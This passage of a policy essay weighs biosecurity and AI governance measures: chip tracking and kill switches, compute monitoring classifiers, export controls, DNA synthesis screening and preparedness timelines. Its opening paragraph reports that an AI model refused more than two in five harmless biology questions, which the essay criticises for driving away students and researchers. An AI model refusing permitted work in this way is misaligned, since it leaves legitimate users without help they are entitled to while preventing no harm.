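Every barrier also stops some people it shouldn't. SecureBio measures the share of harmless biology questions that a model answers. For one Anthropic model, this rose from about 37 to 57 per cent in early November 2026, which still left more than two in five unanswered. After a few refusals, a student or vaccine researcher may well switch to a model with weaker safeguards, and the first model's safeguard will then have driven away a legitimate user without preventing any harm.

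Supervised access gives companies the power to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. Remote disabling would concentrate power much more, because whoever held the keys could shut down another country's data centres. Ansari considers this objection more serious than the technical ones. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would help, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

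Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a security processor. Every device would contain both processors and lock itself if their outputs differed, so neither bloc could use a hidden backdoor alone. As an illustration, they put the overhead at 10 per cent of the chip's cost instead of 5. Someone would still have to build an enclosure that both sides trust.

The *Chip Security Act* is much more modest. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes says only that the law doesn't require them.

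Monitoring can also flag a lot of innocent activity. Ansari mentions classifiers that identify AI training on a computing cluster with 95 per cent accuracy when the users cooperate. Suppose one job in a hundred is the kind a regulator wants to find, and the classifier misses 5 per cent of those jobs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. About five out of six alarms would then be false. Such an alarm may justify questioning the customer, but it would hardly justify a penalty.

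Other countries can retaliate or refuse to cooperate, as China did when it restricted rare-earth exports in 2025. They can also reject the product. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The Reuters report doesn't mention tracking, but a government that hesitates over ordinary American chips would probably object more to ones that report their location.

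One country's law can still influence foreign companies that want to sell there. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects this to spread DNA screening, because suppliers abroad may adopt American standards to sell to American laboratories. This incentive won't affect a supplier with no interest in the American market, and an attacker needs only one such supplier. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives, which would leave fewer of them.

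### Using the delay to prepare

Some analysts think that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever governments do, and that society should prepare. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It proposes keeping export controls but relying on several layers of governance. This is sensible only if someone has to get past each layer in turn. Three leaky controls on three alternative routes can provide very little protection, because someone needs to get past only one of them.

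Preparation works whichever route an attacker took. A vaccine protects people whether the pathogen's designer used a hosted model, a stolen one or none, and it would help in a natural pandemic too. 王 reports that Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness. However, relying on preparation means accepting some harm. Preparation also takes time, so people who favour it have a reason to support restrictions that delay the danger.

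The value of the delay depends on how quickly defenders act. Suppose a dangerous biological skill appears in a closed model in December 2026, and open models trail by seven months, roughly the average gap between Chinese and American models. The skill would be freely available in July 2027, but the American screening policy, which the White House issued 15 months late, doesn't take full effect until October 2027.

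Screening rules that cover private buyers would take longer. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier early in the session that begins in January 2027, and to give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules, so even on that schedule they might not arrive until 2028. To cover the extra time, the restrictions on models would have to delay the skill by several more months, or Congress and the agencies would have to move faster than they have so far.
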